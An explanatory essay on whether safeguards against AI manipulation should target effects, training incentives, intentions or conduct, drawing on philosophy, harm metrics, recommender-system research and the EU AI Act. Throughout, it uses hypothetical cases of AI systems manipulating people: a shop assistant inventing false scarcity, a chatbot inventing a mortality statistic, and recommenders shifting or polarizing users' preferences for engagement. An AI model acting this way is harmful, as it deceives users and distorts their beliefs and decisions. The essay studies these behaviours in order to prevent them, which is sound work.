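# Should safeguards against AI manipulation target effects, incentives or intentions?

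## What a safeguard against AI manipulation can aim at

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that gets people to believe, want or do something without giving them good reasons or forcing them. AI systems may manipulate their users because an owner wants it, or because training unintentionally produced the habit. People who want to prevent this disagree about what a safeguard should act on. Some would judge a system by its effects on people, some would change what its training or its owner rewards, and some would try to find out what the system is aiming at. A fourth approach, found in the written rules AI companies give their models, restricts the means of influence a system may use.

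Suppose a customer of an online shop is hesitating over a pair of boots. The shop's AI assistant writes that only two pairs remain in her size, although the warehouse holds three hundred, and she buys the boots.

An auditor who targets effects asks whether the customer would have bought these boots, today and at this price, had she known the true stock. The baseline is what she would have done without the false message. If she would have bought them anyway, the message left her with a false belief but did not change her decision.

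An auditor who targets incentives can ignore this customer and look at how the developer trained the assistant and how the shop earns money. If completed sales raised the assistant's score in training, then training rewarded false urgency whenever it led to a sale.

An auditor of intentions mainly wants to know why the assistant wrote the line. The assistant may have chosen the message because it would hurry the customer. Or it may have copied a figure from a stock database last updated on Tuesday, and would have done so even if scarcity put customers off.

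An auditor who judges conduct checks the statement against the warehouse records and a rule against false claims of scarcity. The assistant broke the rule, and the stale database is an excuse only if the rule allows for honest mistakes.

### How a language model could learn to do this

The assistant is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that writing well. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, the result gets a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored higher. The model need not have the reward as a goal or have any information about it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict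 their ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that either stage of training could teach a model to manipulate. A model can imitate the manipulative talk that fills novels and web pages, and rewarding it for approval gives it a reason to obtain approval by any means that works. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the confident tone won over the raters. The paper passes on this suggestion, but nobody had established it.

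The difference between the two stages matters in the boots example because sales copy on the web is full of false claims of scarcity. The assistant might have learned the line by imitation, even if nobody rewarded it for a sale.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families.

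The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The textbook case is a subliminal advertisement that actually worked. If "bypass" means skipping deliberation altogether, the definition covers almost nothing that people ordinarily call manipulation, because someone being guilt-tripped still deliberates. If it means any influence that is not strictly rational, the definition covers even dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

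Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend a middle version on which manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But many people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that most overt cases are failed attempts at covert influence. That reply fits a clumsy guilt trip better than nagging, which works because the parent notices it.

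A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. In the best-known version, Robert Noggle's from 1996, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The boots example also fits this definition, since the customer acquires a false belief and an unfounded sense of urgency. But Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a case the definition can leave out. A husband who cooks badly tells his wife to eat the food or he will hurt himself, and she need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate.

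That case belongs with the third family, which treats manipulation as pressure. The manipulator attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusal, though not one serious enough to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a physician who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Most writers in this family claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves it unclear why the two share a name. Some philosophers have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover the ordinary use of the word.

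The neighbouring concepts are somewhat easier to separate:

- Persuasion, in the narrow sense, offers people reasons that they can examine and reject.
- Coercion cuts down a person's options until only one is reasonable. It leaves her judgement intact, and she normally knows that it is happening.
- Deception aims to produce a belief that the deceiver thinks false. Susser and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, and so do Carroll and colleagues. Manipulation can also use true statements: someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight can tell him about real plane crashes.

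The border between manipulation and coercion is still in dispute. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person notices but does not assent to should be called coercion. Nagging and emotional blackmail would then no longer count as manipulation, as they do under the pressure account.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator influences someone both intentionally and covertly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting the other person to do something and to be reckless about how. The manipulator need not even be aware of having that aim.

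Klenk moves further from intention and describes manipulation as a kind of negligence. A manipulator uses whatever works, including good reasons, whereas a persuader chooses a method because it will show the other person the reasons. For example, a politician might win office with sound arguments for protecting the environment but not care about it. On this view, people can manipulate without intending to mislead anyone, because their fault is failing to care whether they show others the reasons.

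In *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp and colleagues leave intention out of their account of manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a plain-language version of the argument, imagines an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show users what interests them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. Because both sympathetic and horrified users keep watching, the algorithm ends up serving extremist videos alongside advertisements for guns, which the engineer did not foresee.

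A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention can include too much. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and is suddenly desperate to drink. The stranger has influenced him and bypassed his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore also require that the behaviour exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face does not meet this condition, but the algorithm's recommendations do, because training kept them for the viewing time they produced.

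This condition suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since such training preserves behaviour because of its results. The assistant manipulated the customer if training preserved the line about the boots because it sold boots, but not if the figure came from a stale database. What was going on inside the assistant doesn't affect the verdict. The account has in effect replaced a fact about the system's aims with a fact about its training history, which an auditor of incentives already examines.

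### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation vary and report what makes each one hard to apply, but they do not pick a definition.

| Axis | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Influencing a person in a certain way raises the reward that the system receives in training | A system may never act on an incentive, and may manipulate without one |
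| Intent | The system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective | Researchers agree neither on a measure nor on a threshold |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | People are ignorant of many things about software, and it is unclear which ignorance counts |
| Harm | The person is worse off than she would have been without the influence | Someone has to choose the baseline and decide which changes are bad |

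"Intent" here does not imply consciousness or moral status, and it has several formal definitions. Carroll and colleagues see a drawback in leaving it out of a definition of manipulation. During training, a system sometimes tries actions more or less at random, and it might once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded without doing it consistently. A definition based only on the other three axes would call that manipulation, although it looks more like an accident.

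Incentives and intent are also possible targets for a safeguard. Effects include harm and changes in what a customer believes or buys. Covertness doesn't fit under a single target, because it can concern either the customer's understanding of what is happening to her or the assistant's conduct, such as whether it discloses that it earns a commission.

### Why a definition does not settle the target

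Laws against drink-driving exist to prevent crashes, but the police enforce them by measuring the alcohol on a driver's breath. Although many drunk drivers get home safely and some crashes involve only sober drivers, the test is useful because alcohol is a common cause of crashes and an officer can measure it at the roadside. A safeguard against manipulation can likewise target a cause or symptom of manipulation rather than its defining feature.

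Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. Even a system with random settings has a tiny chance of manipulating as severely as possible. Yet they expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so changing those incentives could prevent it. They also think reducing covertness would help, whether or not covertness belongs in the definition of manipulation. Including intent would make the definition more exact, but they call intent difficult to target because nobody agrees on how to measure it.

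In the shop example, the developer could address a cause by no longer rewarding the assistant for sales. Or the shop could address a symptom by checking every statement about stock against the warehouse before the customer sees it. Neither safeguard requires anyone to decide what the assistant intended.

There is a serious objection to separating the two questions so cleanly. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that engineers who start from different conceptions of manipulation will probably build different systems. His example is a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and says that she should be ashamed of the meal she ordered. An engineer who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will check whether the user can tell what the assistant is doing, and may well approve this message because the shaming is open. An engineer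 who thinks of manipulation as pressure would remove it.

Klenk is right that a definition decides what counts as a failure, and a developer who doesn't know what counts as a failure cannot tell whether a safeguard works. He also warns against choosing the widest definition to be safe, because it may impose too many requirements on designers. That doesn't mean work on safeguards has to wait for philosophers to agree. Anne Barnhill, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests finding the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation. In the boots example, the complaint is about a false statement that hurried a purchase, which people can object to under any of the three families.

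### What a target has to do

A safeguard may have to do three separate jobs. Developers have to specify how the model should behave, which some do in a published document called a model specification. They have to train the model to behave that way, and they or an outsider have to assess whether it does. A target that works for one job can be useless for another. "Do not try to manipulate the user" is easy to write into a specification, but a trainer needs something to score and an assessor needs something to observe. Rewards for sales are conceptually fairly easy to remove from training, but an assessor still has to examine the finished assistant, because it may have learned sales techniques from old sales copy.

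A target's quality depends partly on its measurability, meaning whether people with realistic access can establish that the feature is present. Anyone with the stock records can quickly check the claim about the boots, but measuring its effect on purchases requires comparing many customers, some of whom didn't see the message.

A target also has to generalize to more capable systems. A filter for false claims of scarcity may be adequate for the present assistant, but a more persuasive one could sell the same boots with well-chosen, well-timed true remarks that the filter wouldn't catch.

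Finally, a safeguard can fail by letting manipulation through or by blocking influence that people want. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, which would let less manipulation through. Carroll and colleagues respond with the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises. The system is meant to change what the student believes, the student may have asked for this, and the system would be useless without an incentive to influence her.

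## The case for targeting effects

People who judge influence by its effects have no objection to the mathematics tutor, because the student gets better at mathematics, which is what she wanted. On this view, a safeguard should act only when influence makes people's beliefs, decisions or lives worse.

The simplest argument for targeting effects is that harm to people is the reason anyone worries about manipulation. If an assistant schemed against its users for a year without changing anything they believed, bought or felt, its developer would have good reason to find out what was wrong with it, but no user would have lost anything.

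Targeting effects also lets auditors assess a system without knowing what goes on inside it. They can compare customers who saw a message with customers who did not, without having to determine whether a language model has aims. Medical regulators similarly approve some drugs based on trials, although nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

Safeguards that target effects can also cover harm that nobody intended. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes a British coroner's finding that a recommender system, a program that picks which posts a user sees, contributed to a teenager's death after showing them large amounts of material about self-harm. The case for preventing such a death is the same whether or not the platforms' staff or software aimed to cause it.

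Testing for effects requires deciding which effects count. An auditor could score what people believe, how well they decide or how well off they end up.

### Scoring beliefs, decisions and welfare

A credence is how probable someone thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the customer's credence that the boots are waterproof is 0.6 and the assistant persuades her to raise it to 0.8. If the boots are waterproof, her score improves from (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If they leak, the same change worsens her score from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.8² = 0.64.

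Often nobody yet knows whether a claim is true, but an auditor can still judge the AI's influence against the evidence. If the evidence gives the claim probability p, the expected Brier score of a credence c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, so influence improves a customer's expected score when it moves her credence closer to p. Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 is an improvement whenever p is above 0.7.

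For decisions, the natural measure is regret, which is the value of the best option open to a person minus the value of the one she took, both judged by her own goals. Suppose the customer cares only about price, and a shop across the street sells the same boots for £20 less. If the false message had not hurried her, she would have compared prices and bought them there, so her regret is £20 against a baseline of zero. The auditor should use the values that a well-informed person could have expected at the time, because otherwise every unlucky purchase will look like manipulation.

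Welfare is harder to define. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They compare how well off she is with how well off she would have been under a chosen default action, and count only the shortfall:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

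U is the person's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by her own standards. The expectation is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is defined symmetrically, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in her expected utility.

Their medical example shows why harm and benefit should be kept separate. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, but it cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, whereas treatment 2 kills such a patient in a tenth of cases, so its expected harm is 0.1.

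A trial that compared survival rates could not tell the two apart. On those figures alone, harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. Persuasion has the same problem. A budgeting assistant that increases its users' average savings may be helping nearly everyone a little, or helping many of them a lot while persuading a few to make ruinous decisions.

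Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from whatever the system maximizes. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in circumstances. The penalty can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and gave up only 2 per cent of the treatment effect. A drug trial can't show whether the same is possible for persuasion.

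*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) comes closer to persuasion, because it applies the idea of counterfactual harm to software that advises human experts. It measures harm against the expert's unaided prediction, so the software can cause harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone. The designer sets a limit on expected harm and looks for settings that keep it below that limit.

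### The smoker and the invented statistic

Tomasz smokes, but he wants to see his grandchildren grow up and would gladly quit for a better chance of it. A chatbot tells him that 70 per cent of smokers his age die within ten years. The figure is invented and far too high, but his credence in it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and he quits that evening.

The message did serious damage by the belief criterion, worsening his Brier score from 0.04 to 0.81, but it helped by the decision criterion. Given the true risks, quitting was already the best choice by his own goals, so the lie reduced his regret to zero by getting him to quit.

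Under the welfare criterion, whether the lie harmed Tomasz depends on the life he would otherwise have had. If he was heading for lung cancer, the lie benefited him enormously. But some people smoke all their lives and never fall ill from it. If Tomasz would have been one of them, quitting has given him only withdrawal symptoms and some extra weight, so it has harmed him even though it was still a good decision. An auditor who can't tell which outcome he would have had would have to report some expected harm alongside a larger expected benefit.

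Each criterion leaves something out. The Brier score doesn't weight beliefs by importance, so a false belief about a football result counts as much as one about cancer. The score also depends on which belief the auditor tests. The friend who hears about real plane crashes ends up with more accurate beliefs about those crashes but a worse estimate of how dangerous flying is.

Regret is measured against whatever goals a person has. If the chatbot had talked Tomasz out of caring about his grandchildren, he could have kept smoking without regret by his new goals, although many people would call that the worse manipulation.

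The welfare criterion permits lying to people for their own good. Some people don't mind milder forms of benevolent influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where making people opt out instead of opting in greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia. They add that one could still call such nudges harmful because they override people's autonomy. The definition of Richens and colleagues can accommodate this objection, since their utility function can depend on the action itself as well as its outcome. If Tomasz would hate to have been deceived, the auditor can count the deception itself as a harm. That repairs the criterion, but the measurement of the chatbot's effects then includes a judgement about its conduct.

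### Choosing the baseline

All of these measurements compare a person with how she would have been otherwise, so someone has to decide what "otherwise" means. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, though he would have been happier with them. It would be odd to say that she harmed him, so the right comparison is a world in which she keeps them. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the right comparison is a world in which she hands them over. Richens and colleagues conclude that no default comparison fits every situation, and that whoever asks about harm has to specify one.

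For an AI assistant, the choice of baseline depends on what the assistant owes the user. Suppose the shop's assistant doesn't mention a cheaper pair that would suit the customer equally well. Its silence costs her nothing compared with having no assistant, but it costs her the difference in price compared with having an honest adviser. Better measurement won't resolve disagreement about which baseline to use, because that disagreement is about whether the assistant had a duty to advise her.

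Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being used as the standard. Roughly, an action is harmful if it causes a person to end up below that level when she could have been better off. Richens and colleagues doubt thresholds of this kind, because a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed the winner even though she is still rich. Beckers and colleagues could reply that the level may vary from case to case and should here be set at the full winnings, but choosing the level then takes as much judgement as choosing the default action.

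Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise can also miss harm if somebody else would have done the same thing. If this shop's assistant had not hurried the customer, a rival shop's assistant might have done so an hour later, and the comparison would then show no harm. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by leaving the rival's reaction out of the comparison, a method also used in work on training incentives.

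A reader's opinions also change over a year regardless of what she reads, and a good news service should change some of them. If the baseline were her initial opinions, accurate reporting that changed her mind would count as harm.

One option is to let people choose their own baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This approach has the advantage of relying on what people themselves want. But a platform that makes its money from attention has little reason to respect the answers, and a system may reshape someone's tastes so thoroughly that they approve of the result.

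### Training a recommender against its effects

In principle, developers can act on a system's effects before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out how to do this for changes in people's tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Researchers can estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences by testing it on a model of those users. They train the model to predict each user's next choice, using records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. To make each prediction, the model must estimate the user's current preferences and apply an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers then run the new recommender on the model instead of on real users and see how the predicted preferences change.

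"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" defines some "safe shifts" in a user's preferences and treats large departures from them as suspect, without trying to say which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural shift", the change that would occur if the recommender showed content at random. Ideally, the natural shift would be how someone's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody has data on such a person, so the paper uses random content as a substitute.

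The penalty adds three scores for each item a user picks: how much she values it now, how much she would have valued it with her initial preferences, and how much she would have valued it after seeing random content. A recommender that changes her tastes to make her easier to please gains on the first score but loses on the other two.

The test used simulated users whose behaviour followed an economic model of changing preferences. In two regions of the range of possible tastes, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards one spot. One that looked only a single step ahead did the same, but more weakly. This is a reason to watch effects directly, since shortening the system's horizon did not stop it from shifting users' tastes.

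| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement out of users by giving them things their earlier selves would not have valued at all. The penalty largely prevented this. The improvement in the total is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized systems were optimized for that total. However, the researchers' plots also show that users' preferences stayed visibly closer to the safe shifts with the penalty.

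They describe the loss of engagement as slight. For the long-term recommender it was about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company that sells advertising might not consider slight.

A real developer would have to rely on the learned model of users, which made mistakes. When the researchers used it both to train and to evaluate the unpenalized long-term recommender, it estimated the total at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalized system higher, but its error favoured the unpenalized one, which a safeguard most needs to catch. An auditor using a fixed pass mark might have approved it.

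The researchers built the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they say they cannot guarantee that the method would work on real people. The baseline problem also remains. Carroll and colleagues pointed out a year later that people might drift towards more polarized politics without a recommender, and that it is unclear what "without a recommender" means. It could mean random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's service or no platform at all. Penalizing every unfamiliar change also penalizes changes that people welcome. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz, which she would never have found in a random feed, she may be delighted, but the penalty counts her new taste against the system.

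### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets out a prohibition that rests largely on effects. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Pingen (2025) gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 as €35 million or 7 per cent of annual global turnover.

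Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the opening of the provision, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the whole of it into elements:

- The prohibition covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It can therefore reach the shop as well as the developer.
- The system has to deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This is a condition on the means of influence.
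- It has to do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. Either is enough for this condition, so it can cover an accident.
- The distortion has to work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Here the law builds in a baseline.
- The practice has to cause significant harm to them or to someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

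The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The message about the boots was deceptive and changed a decision, but the customer lost only £20. The chatbot that frightened Tomasz is probably excluded too, unless a court counted giving up smoking as a significant harm.

Most commentators think that the provision does not require intention. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, draws this conclusion from the words "effect of". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees, and adds that the final text is broader than the Commission's original proposal. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of February 2025, as DLA Piper summarizes them, it is enough that the system deploys manipulative techniques, even if no human intended to deceive anyone. British rules on market manipulation do not require intention either,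 as Carroll and colleagues note.

The word "purposefully" is harder to reconcile with the guidelines' reading. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which commented on an earlier draft that already contained the term, took it to refer to the AI system's intent. If a court agreed, a regulator would have to establish something about the system's aims. The guidelines' reading avoids this requirement but gives "purposefully" little meaning.

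The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, formally issued in July 2025, can't settle the matter. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) calls them a first interpretation that may change with practical experience.

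Franklin and colleagues also found the draft's central terms too vague to apply. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last condition is circular, because the provision is supposed to identify manipulation.

Franklin and colleagues' objection to the word "behaviour" is stronger. A system might change what someone wants now and affect what she does only much later, so a test that looks for a distorted decision could miss it. The recommender in the simulation, for example, changed people's tastes a little at a time, and each choice they made suited the tastes they had by then. The researchers wanted the Act to cover preferences explicitly, but the final text still refers to behaviour.

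Krook has a similar worry about chatbots that people use for emotional support. He argues that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations in which a chatbot keeps reinforcing a user's low mood. To act against such a chatbot, an authority would have to find a decision that the user would not otherwise have made, and say how those months would have gone without the chatbot.

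## The case for removing incentives in training

The developer of a chatbot like the one in Krook's example could instead make sure that a user's low mood never raises the chatbot's reward. Training would then give the chatbot no incentive to deepen that mood, and the developer wouldn't need to know how any particular user would otherwise have felt.

The main attraction of this approach is that it requires developers to specify and detect less. Rewarding a recommender for giving its users the right preferences requires writing down which preferences are right, a task that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call unenviable in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A filter works only if someone can recognize manipulative tactics, including new ones, and a test of intentions works only if someone can determine what the system intends. If the system gets no reward for changing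 a user's mind, training doesn't favour any tactic for doing it, whether or not anyone can recognize that tactic. Bans on commission for financial advisers rest on a similar idea.

Removing incentives to manipulate also suits capable systems. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that people can use a system's incentives to predict its behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how it works inside, as long as it is competent enough to do what raises its score. A more competent system should follow its incentives more closely, which is a much bigger problem for anyone relying on a filter than for a developer who has removed the incentive.

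### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Before removing an incentive, a developer has to find it. Researchers do this with a causal influence diagram, a drawing that shows a decision, the things it affects and the score that the decision-maker is trying to raise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a recommender that chooses posts for a social media user. Their diagram takes four steps to build:

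1. Draw a square for the action, which is the choice of posts.
2. Draw a diamond for the utility, the number that training raises. Here it is the number of clicks.
3. Draw circles for the relevant parts of the world, known as state or structure nodes. These are the user's original opinions, the recommender's model of those opinions, and her opinions after she has read the posts.
4. Draw an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. The posts affect both her later opinions and her clicks, and her later opinions also affect her clicks. Her original opinions affect her later ones and the recommender's model. An arrow from the model to the posts shows what information the recommender has when it chooses.

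An instrumental control incentive is possible on a variable exactly when the arrows lead from the action to that variable and on to the utility. The user's later opinions meet this condition because the posts change them and they affect her clicks. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but they don't meet the condition because the recommender can't change them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the condition as the system having both the ability and a motive to influence the variable.

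Everitt and colleagues suggest that the motive might arise if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, because a recommender could then get more clicks by first showing users posts that stir up strong emotions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, so that later ones catering to the polarized views succeeded more consistently.

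The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the total reward, X the variable and d some alternative action. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of acting,

E[U with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the system knows when it acts. In the left one, the system still takes its best action, but X has the value it would have had under d. If that substitution changes the expected reward, the system earns some of its reward by controlling X.

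The definition leaves out side effects. If the best recommender happens to make its users sadder, but their sadness doesn't affect clicks, then it has no incentive to make them sad.

The graphical test can rule out an incentive, since there can be none without a path. Finding a path shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't compare the strength of two incentives and that it depends on drawing the right arrows. A developer often knows some of the arrows from the design, such as what goes into the reward, but can't tell that way whether a message changes somebody's mood, because that depends on people.

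In the boots example, the path runs from the assistant's message to the customer's belief about the stock, then to her purchase and the reward. The developer can hardly remove the first link, since an assistant whose messages never changed a belief could not inform anyone. The remaining option is to remove the connection between her belief and the reward.

### Taking the user's mind out of the reward

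Everitt and colleagues propose using a frozen preference model to remove a recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions. The developer trains a separate model of what the user liked at the start, stops updating it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward, because the frozen model's predictions stay the same. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts that the user would have liked at the start, because those raise predicted clicks.

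This works only if the frozen model accurately describes the original user. Most click records come from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, and a model fitted to those records may reflect that change. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that if people reacted differently to posts, the click records would differ, and so would the model fitted to them and the recommender's behavior. On one plausible reading, the recommender is therefore still adapting to how people can be influenced, even though the simple diagram shows no incentive.

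Path-specific objectives, proposed by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, generalize the frozen model. The developer first marks part of the world as delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might qualify because there may be no defensible ranking of them, and an asset's price might qualify because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

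The developer then chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate state would have developed under it. The system's real action earns whatever reward it would have earned if the delicate state had followed that baseline:

- ordinary score of action a = U(a, delicate state as it develops after a)
- path-specific score of action a = U(a, delicate state as it develops after the default)

Suppose the shop's developer marks the customer's belief about the stock as delicate. The ordinary score for the message "only two pairs remain" includes every sale the false belief causes. The path-specific score counts only the sales the shop would have made if the customer had read the message but kept the belief about the stock she would have had without it. A message that works only through that belief therefore scores no higher than sending no message.

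In Carroll and Dragan's simulation, the penalty counted a user's new taste for jazz against the recommender. Under a path-specific objective, the new taste neither raises nor lowers the recommender's reward. This objective still needs a baseline, which is just as hard to choose, but mistakes in the baseline are less dangerous here. As long as the baseline estimate doesn't depend on what the system does, the system gains nothing by changing the delicate state, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

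Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short one. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

An ordinary agent pushes the person off the path and gets a reward of 10. If the designers had known to set a penalty of 11 for pushing, that plan would have been worth −1. The corrected agent takes the long way, for a reward of 1, even without that penalty, because its objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, in which case the short way achieves nothing.

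| Agent | What it does | Reward received | Reward with the harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes advantage of the open path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think this is the right behaviour in many cases, because the agent adapts to the world as it finds it without using the person as a means. The same behaviour is less attractive in a shop, where an assistant trained this way would have no reason to tell a customer that the boots were scarce, but would also have no reason to correct her if she already believed they were.

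### Harm that nobody rewarded

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested their method on a simulated recommender designed by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. Small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more loyal and used the platform more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst-performing networks with copies of the best, which favoured networks that had made their users more predictable.

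The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as open to influence, because they held that a platform may win loyalty by giving good service. In the corrected version, they judged the networks by the clicks the networks would have received if preferences had followed a baseline. Over 100 repetitions, the correction slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. As intended, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. Three ways of setting the baseline gave similar results.

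The correction slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' preferences, because the simulated users grew fonder of anything they saw. Accurate recommenders sped up the drift because they show users the same topics repeatedly. An earlier remedy, which kept moving the networks to new groups of users, slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and the drift then increased.

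Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be damaged by side effects the system has no incentive to cause. A puzzle box comes apart easily for someone who presses the right spots, but it survives being dropped or used as a mallet. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

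They also describe how that could fail. The posts that a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that would radicalize her. A recommender rewarded only for matching her current interests would then radicalize her, even though the change would not increase its reward. The self-harm material in the British coroner's case could have reached the teenager in the same way, through a recommender that kept supplying more of what had held their attention.

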